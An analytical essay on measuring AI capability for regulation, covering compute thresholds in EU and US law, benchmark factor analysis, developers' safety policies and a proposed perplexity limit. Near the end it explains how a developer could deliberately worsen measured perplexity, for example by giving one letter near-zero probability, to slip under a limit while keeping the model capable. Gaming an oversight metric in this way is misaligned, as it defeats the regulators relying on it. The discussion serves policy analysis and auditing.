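The best defence is that researchers can measure the gain separately. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes experiments in which researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with and without certain improvements. An improvement had a gain of 2 if it let the model reach the same loss with half the compute. A developer can measure such gains on small models, use them to predict the loss of a large one, and then train the large model to check the prediction. This isn't circular, because the prediction doesn't use the large model's performance. Researchers could also estimate a gain from mathematics benchmarks and test whether it predicts programming scores.

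Efficiency gains measured on small models may not apply to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with LSTMs, the design they largely replaced. From these experiments, Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The same large model could therefore have an effective compute 20,000 times its actual compute when compared with an LSTM, but no more than its actual compute when compared with another modern transformer. Effective compute is hard to interpret without knowing which older method it refers to and at what scale.

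Distillation causes a further problem because it can make a small model much better without helping the developer build one better than the teacher. DistilBERT's figures imply an efficiency gain of about 30 times, but a student given 30 times as much compute would run out of things to learn from its teacher long before it matched a model trained in the ordinary way with 900 times the student's original compute.

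### Separating size from ability

Researchers meet a similar circularity when they try to infer which abilities underlie benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs. The median correlation was .79 for pairs in the same subject area and .68 for pairs in different areas. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is good convergent evidence but weak discriminant evidence, since a mathematics benchmark should correlate much more strongly with another mathematics benchmark than with one in another subject. One reason for the small gap is that large, recent models beat small, old ones at almost everything.

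Kearns examines two common methods of extracting abilities from scores, and argues that both confuse ability with size. The first is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to analyse human tests. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error:

score = (weight₁ × ability₁) + (weight₂ × ability₂) + … + error

The program uses only the scores to find the abilities and weights that best reproduce the correlations between them. Suppose researchers gave reading, arithmetic and drawing tests to children aged five to fifteen. The older children would do better on all three, so the program would probably find one dominant "ability" that was mostly age. Language models vary in size far more than these children vary in age. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit benchmark scores to categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities,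 which Freiesleben recommends as a starting point. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, but they found one factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variation and called it artificial general ability. Kearns thinks such factors mostly reflect model size.

The second method, observational scaling laws, comes from computer science. Ordinary scaling laws predict a benchmark score directly from a model's size. This newer version first condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers, then uses those to predict performance on other tasks. It condenses the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first combination again tends to follow size. This analysis also has no error term, so it treats all the variation it captures as ability. If an unusual answer format lowers some models' scores on one benchmark by ten points,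 the analysis may count that drop as a difference in ability. The measured ability then depends on the quirks of that benchmark and may predict other tasks less well.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the useful part of each method:

1. A model's size affects each of several hidden abilities, as in a scaling law. Two models of the same size can still differ in ability.
2. The abilities affect the benchmark scores along an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing.
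3. Each score also includes an error specific to that benchmark, as in a latent factor model.

Kearns tested the model on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results for models that anyone can download. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including logical deduction, counting objects and detecting sarcasm. Model size alone explained 12 to 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48 after Kearns removed the effect of size, so size accounts for only part of the agreement between tasks.

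In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The first was strongest in simple tasks such as counting, the second in tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third in problems that require keeping track of several steps. Each factor appeared at a larger model size than the one before.

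Kearns says that explicitly accounting for size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion. But Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size, and its main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference to the pattern. Adding size improved the model on two statistics that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, but made it slightly worse on the four other measures of fit that Kearns reports.

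Kearns then compared how well the methods predict performance on a new task. Each method derived abilities from 18 of the 19 tasks. Kearns used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the remaining task to estimate how those abilities relate to performance on it, and then predicted the highest 20 per cent. The table gives the average squared error over all 19 tasks.

| Method | Average error on the highest scores |
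|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Size alone did much worse than either method that used other benchmark scores, so a developer predicting how a model will do on a new task should look at its results on similar tasks as well as its size. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .64). About 70 per cent of its average advantage came from a single task, working out when someone could have been at a place.

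Kearns measures model size by the number of parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as training it on 1 trillion, yet Kearns's analysis would treat the two resulting models as equally large. Repeating the analysis with training compute would show whether some of the ability it attributes to other causes comes from training on more tokens.

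## What a compute threshold in law can establish

Several laws now impose duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed number of operations to train. Training compute can rank two leading models incorrectly by capability, but officials may need it only to decide which models to examine. How much evidence is needed to support such a threshold depends on what the law requires of developers who exceed it.

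### What each rule counts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. The threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

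In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies training models above that threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the models from theft, and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, according to the legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

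States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models.

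New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, according to the New York State Senate's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

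California's compute threshold is part of a definition, while the EU's is the basis for a presumption about what a model can do. Under California's law, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model" even if it can barely write a sentence, provided that it is broadly trained and designed for general use. Evidence about a particular model's abilities can show that the EU's presumption is wrong, but it can't refute California's definition, though the definition may still be useless.

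The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that lawmakers chose 10²⁵ FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train. This reason does not involve estimates of the brain. The figure of 10²⁵ in Sandberg and Bostrom's table of brain simulations is a rate per second rather than a total, so the match is a coincidence.

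### From operations to a legal duty

A compute threshold rests on a chain of inferences like the one Kane asked test users to write out.

| Step | What it assumes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to training compute | The developer counts the right operations and counts them correctly | Strong for the arithmetic, but which operations belong in the total is partly a convention |
| Training compute to general capability | Models trained with more compute can do more | Strong within a model family, moderate between developers, poor across years |
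| General to dangerous capability | A model that is good at most things is also good at harmful ones | Plausible, but mostly assumed |
| Dangerous capability to risk | Someone would misuse the ability, or the model would, and safeguards would fail | Depends mostly on facts that compute doesn't describe |
| Risk to legal duty | The duty prevents enough harm to justify its cost | A policy judgement, informed by evidence |

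The third step is plausible because many skills have both good and bad uses. A model that can find a flaw in a program in order to repair it can probably find one to exploit. But the relation can't be the same for every danger. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes that Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The drafters evidently thought that a specialised model could deserve attention even if it was trained with far less compute.

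The EU's AI Act links capability to risk partly by definition, because it describes systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that a developer can't escape the classification by pointing to its safeguards. A model that runs on a company's own servers with filters on every answer therefore gets the same label as an equally capable one that anyone can freely download and alter. That makes sense if the label only decides who must assess the risks, since otherwise a developer could avoid the assessment by asserting that its safeguards work. The label doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

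The last step is easier to justify for light duties than for heavy ones. A weak indication of danger is enough to require a notice, but securing a model against determined thieves takes far more effort and so needs stronger evidence. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone only if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary, and they want tests of the model to determine which protections it ultimately needs.

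*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that even without a statutory threshold, a court might treat a large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the harm its model caused. This use is more demanding than choosing which models to examine, where a regulator can be wrong about many of them. An average relation between compute and danger helps a court much less, because the court is judging one developer and one model. Test results that the developer had seen before release would be better evidence.

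### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates are better indicators of danger than compute. They prefer compute as a first filter because it is easy to calculate and, unlike test results or user numbers, available before training starts. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or its data.

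The Commission's guidelines give a formula for this kind of check:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of the peak achieved

For NVIDIA's H100 chip, the guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, of which training achieves half. At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 23 days. A company would find it hard to run that many chips without its supplier noticing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $11 million, which keeps students and most small firms below the threshold.

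Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that small firms would suffer most if regulators gave up compute thresholds. Without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which only the largest companies could afford. The article proposes using compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide whether to restrict them. The thresholds are meant to catch abilities that no model has yet, which the article predicts will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It would not use them against harms that small models already cause, such as fake sexual images of real people.

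### Hooker's objection

Hooker calls the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and concludes that the existing thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. She finds it striking that in July 2024 no model in public use met the executive order's criteria. The order therefore did not address the harms of existing models, and was based on a belief that larger ones would bring new dangers.

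Cohere, an AI developer whose research arm Hooker led, drew on her essay for its policy paper. Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. It also compares compute with better-established thresholds, such as the birth weight below which doctors treat a baby as at risk. Cohere says the relation between the measure and the harm is clear and well evidenced for those thresholds.

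Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong about individual models, as long as a proper examination follows. This answers the Falcon example fairly well, since a disappointing large model would pass its tests. It is a weaker answer to the opposite case, a small model that is dangerous, because nobody examines models below the threshold.

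Hospitals can test a birth-weight cut-off by following thousands of babies on both sides of it and counting how many fall ill. The executive order set its compute threshold higher than every model then in use, so there were no models above it to study. Its drafters may have been right to look ahead, but they could not know how often the rule would be wrong.

### A screening test with twenty models

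A medical screening test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. A compute threshold has the same two rates, with dangerous models in place of sick people.

Suppose regulators knew the truth about twenty models. The table also shows a second hypothetical set of twenty, trained two years later with the same amounts of compute but better methods.

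| Training compute | Models in each set | Dangerous in the first set | Dangerous two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Below 10²⁴ | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **5** | **14** |

In the first set, a line at 10²⁵ FLOP flags eight models. Four of them are among the five dangerous ones, so sensitivity is 80 per cent. The other four are harmless, and the rule leaves alone the remaining 11 of the 15 harmless models, so specificity is 73 per cent. Moving the line improves one rate at the expense of the other:

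| Line | Models examined | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 | 100% | 40% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 | 80% | 73% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 | 60% | 100% |

If examining a model costs €1 million and a missed dangerous model does €3 million of harm on average, the line at 10²⁶ is cheapest, at €9 million in total (three examinations and two misses). The total is €11 million at 10²⁵ and €14 million at 10²⁴. If a miss does €50 million of harm, the order reverses, with totals of €103 million at 10²⁶, €58 million at 10²⁵ and €14 million at 10²⁴. People who agree about every model in the table can therefore still disagree about where to put the line, because they may estimate the harm from a miss differently.

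With only twenty models, regulators could examine all of them for €20 million. A filter is useful because there are many small models outside the table. If we add 980 harmless models, each trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, examining everything costs €1 billion, while using the 10²⁴ threshold still costs €14 million. These figures illustrate Transformer's argument. The extra models also raise the specificity of the 10²⁵ threshold from 73 to 99.6 per cent, although it is no better at separating the twenty models of concern. A threshold's reported accuracy therefore means little unless we know which models were counted.

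Tests can also miss dangerous models. If the 10²⁵ threshold selects 80 per cent of dangerous models for testing and the tests detect 90 per cent of those, together they catch only 72 per cent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9).

Regulators can't fill in such a table for real models because there is no agreed list of dangerous ones. They could still learn something about the dangerous models that the threshold misses by testing a random sample of models below it. Testing only the models above it can reveal false alarms but not these misses.

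### Where the cut-off falls

Any cut-off treats nearly identical cases differently. The law imposes duties for a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP that it does not impose for one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Based on the average relation Mertens and colleagues found, the extra compute would raise a benchmark score of 50 per cent by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The reported compute can also be inexact, since the Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be over the threshold. For a model near the threshold, the developer's choice of estimation method could determine the model's legal status.

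The Commission explained its reasoning in more detail for a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It wanted this threshold to match the compute typically used to train models with about a billion parameters, and listed eight examples with 0.6 to 3.8 billion. Training them took from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model with the most parameters used the least compute. The Commission had first proposed a different value, but changed it after removing several models that universities and non-profits had trained for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the law should cover. A test publisher faces the same choice when it decides whose scores will set the pass mark.

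Under the guidelines, this threshold isn't enough on its own to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, and uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

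### When methods improve and the number stays the same

In the hypothetical example, better methods spread dangerous abilities to models trained with less compute. Two years later, the 10²⁵ threshold still flags eight models, but 14 are now dangerous, so sensitivity falls from 80 to 57 per cent. Specificity rises to 100 per cent because all eight flagged models are now dangerous. A regulator who looked only at those eight would think the rule had improved.

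Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10²³ in two years.

Larger compute budgets have the opposite effect. If every developer in the example also used five times as much compute each year, all 14 models that started above 10²⁴ FLOP would be above 10²⁵ within two years. The fixed threshold would then cover most of the dangerous models again, but it would no longer distinguish the leaders from the rest. It would mainly miss models from developers that adopt new methods without using more compute.

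Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold therefore depends on its purpose. Some tests, like a driving test, set a fixed standard that everyone can meet, while others, like a qualifying race, select the best performers. If a law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, its threshold should fall as better methods make that level reachable with less compute, but if it is meant to cover the leading models, its threshold should rise as they use more compute.

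The EU's standard is relative. The Commission says that what counts as "high-impact capabilities" will change as the most advanced models improve. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it increasingly hard to tie an amount of compute to a level of ability. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's view.

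The weakness of a relative standard is that if helping to build a weapon comes to require little compute, the eleventh or the fiftieth most advanced model may be able to do it too. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the best reason to examine the leading models anyway, which is that they reach new abilities first. Examining them could give other people time to prepare defences before models trained with less compute catch up. That works only if the examination finds the ability and someone acts during the interval, which a sixfold yearly gain would make short.

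Erben and colleagues also concede much of Hooker's point about change. They say the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on other methods, such as longer reasoning and AI-written training text. Frequent updates also make it hard to say when a model has become a new one. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model is released, and recommend regularly reviewing how well it works.

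### Disputes over what to count

Much of the argument in 2024 was about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after pretraining. Heim and Koessler wanted to exclude it from the compute count. They argued that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that nobody could track the compute used in every later adjustment by other companies.

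The second reason is weaker now than it used to be. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, and the EU counts any activity meant to improve the model before release. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, recommend counting everything that directly changes the parameters of the released model, with specific exceptions.

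Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a model on AI-written text must count the computation used to generate that text, including discarded samples, unless the text is publicly accessible. The guidelines make this exception because AI-written text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

Whether a developer publishes synthetic training text can change a model's legal status without changing the model. Suppose a developer uses a 500-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 3 × 10²⁴. If the text stays private, the compute used to generate it counts toward the smaller model's total, which is then 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over the threshold. If the text is publicly accessible, only the training compute counts, and the model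 is well under the threshold. In Messick's terms, that difference is construct-irrelevant variance, since publishing the text doesn't affect what the model can do.

The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" in distillation. An earlier New York State Senate text addressed this gap by covering any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of the distilled model's own training compute. It required the frontier model to have cost more than $100 million in compute. The final law adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and that definition has neither provision.

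Cohere warns that developers may try to get under the threshold instead of making their models safer. Heim and Koessler think this is hard, because cutting compute usually makes a model less capable and so less risky. Their argument holds for a developer that trains the same design for less time, but not for one that moves the work into a category the law doesn't count.

The EU guidelines prevent developers from using the simplest way to stay under a compute threshold, which is to split one training run into several. They treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The compute used to produce any reused parameters also counts, even if the developer calls that earlier stage "research".

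A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company continues the training with 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, and the first neither did nor commissioned the extra training. Read literally, the guidelines make neither company responsible for a model over the threshold, though the Commission says it will judge each case on its facts. A modification on the scale of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would also use less than a third of the original compute.

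Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. The European rule instead sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is 3.3 × 10²⁵, nearly the same as California's figure. For one trained with 10²⁷, the European rule allows about ten times as much modification. The Commission defends the relative threshold by arguing that training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute.

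Officials must also be able to detect false reports. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a compute count based on chips with one based on parameters and tokens, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing counts can expose a wrong figure for a training run officials know about, but finding an undeclared run requires the other methods.

### Contesting and revising the line

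A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because developers allocate their chips in advance, they will often know this before training begins. When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception because it does not match the most advanced models. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, along with details of the model's design and data. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

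This procedure lets evidence about the model override the compute figure, as a sound screening rule should. But it is partly circular, because the Commission will consider how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold when it judges whether the model is among the most advanced. A developer whose whole argument is that compute misrepresents its model will therefore have compute counted against it a second time.

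The EU can correct for models that the threshold misses as well as those it wrongly includes. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. But officials must first learn that a small model is unusually capable, and the model's compute doesn't oblige the developer to notify them.

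The Act also tells the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

California's definition offers no such exceptions, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change it. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, the views of interested groups, whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. The list does not include how many dangerous models the definition would miss, although the legislature acknowledged in the same law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

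## What developers' safety policies measure instead

AI developers' own safety policies mostly tie safeguards to abilities. A policy describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections the developer should have in place by the time a model can do it. Developers call this level of ability a capability threshold. Legal compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for ability. Developers who use capability thresholds don't need that proxy, but they still have to infer what a model could do in the world from what it does in tests.

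### From an ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, sets four thresholds:

| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on the model's conversations, checks on who gets fuller access, and security against theft of the model |
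| New chemical or biological weapons | AI that can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI with enough autonomy, access and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Monitoring, and public reports on the risk |
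| Automated research | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, ambitious security research, and outside review |

Developers can't test the first ability directly, because they would have to ask volunteers to build a weapon. Instead, they give models written questions about laboratory work, watch them plan experiments, or test whether they help beginners with harmless tasks that need similar skills. Cronbach and Meehl described this situation, in which no adequate criterion exists and the case for a test's validity has to rest on a pattern of indirect evidence.

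The third threshold depends partly on how people use the model. If a company moves a model from answering customers' questions to running its training systems, the model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Models with "High" capability, which could increase existing risks of severe harm, need safeguards before release. Models with "Critical" capability, which could create new kinds of risk, also need them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. It also sets lower alert levels on its tests to warn staff before a model reaches a critical level.

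According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's safety policy originally promised that the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also no longer tries to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that the risk is low.

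Kane similarly asked test users to write out their reasoning and defend each step. The weakness, acknowledged in the policy, is that people disagree about what makes an argument strong. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research at the time, it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

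### When compute decided the date of a test

These policies once used increases in compute to determine when to test a model, but the safeguards it needed depended on the test results. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). OpenAI's draft framework of the same year set the threshold at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

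Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer. If a model passed its tests, even a model with six times its effective compute was not supposed to cross the threshold. Developers were to repeat the tests after a fourfold increase, which left some margin for error. But Anthropic reported in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been built to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict abilities at six times the scale. It relied on rough predictions, and thought the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly. If an ability appears suddenly, as accuracy did on the modular arithmetic task that Kearns describes, a small model's failure at a task is weak evidence that a model six times as large would also fail.

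Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions also dropped the fixed multiples. Judgements of capability account for improvements from reinforcement learning and tools, which may barely show up in training compute. However, outsiders can't easily check a developer's judgement that a new model is not "significantly more capable", whereas they can check a compute count against chip records.

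A December 2026 disclosure suggests how much a compute trigger might miss. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They included models that had advanced the frontier. If his figures cover everything that California and New York count, those models are below both states' thresholds.

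### The proposal to limit perplexity

By late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to slow the most advanced AI development, which required a way to measure how advanced a model was. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure was perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for a week earlier.

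Perplexity is another way of writing the cross-entropy loss used in scaling laws. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next in a text, then

log-perplexity = loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4. A model that gave equal probability to four possible tokens at each step would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

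OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss figures in the table. The other columns follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
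| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model gains intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other training methods only harness that intelligence. If so, progress in prediction should drive progress in everything else. Past results give this view some support. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

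Perplexity also has a clear advantage over training compute, because it measures something the model does. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so it meets Borsboom and colleagues' conditions as a measure of text prediction. It also reflects gains from better training methods. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the developer could then train a much better one under a compute limit, but not under a perplexity limit.

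The measure can also reveal changes quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The change may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, although Mowshowitz doubts the explanation.

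### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he thought it had three serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Messick calls this kind of omission construct underrepresentation, and it can even reverse a ranking. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss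 than o3 but scores 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that time came from training after pretraining.

Kaplan also objected that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A developer trying to stay within a perplexity limit wants its model to score worse, like a claimant who exaggerates a head injury on a memory test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would be almost as useful as before, but the first Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, because the model gives Z zero probability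 and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A smaller distortion would be harder to spot. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a developer lowers the model's probability for each of those tokens from one half to one in a billion, the average loss rises by about 0.02. That cancels most of a year's progress at the 2022 to 2025 rate. This is construct-irrelevant variance that the developer added on purpose. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden ability. They admit that some cases would be unclear, such as when a developer changes its training objective for good reasons and gets a worse perplexity.

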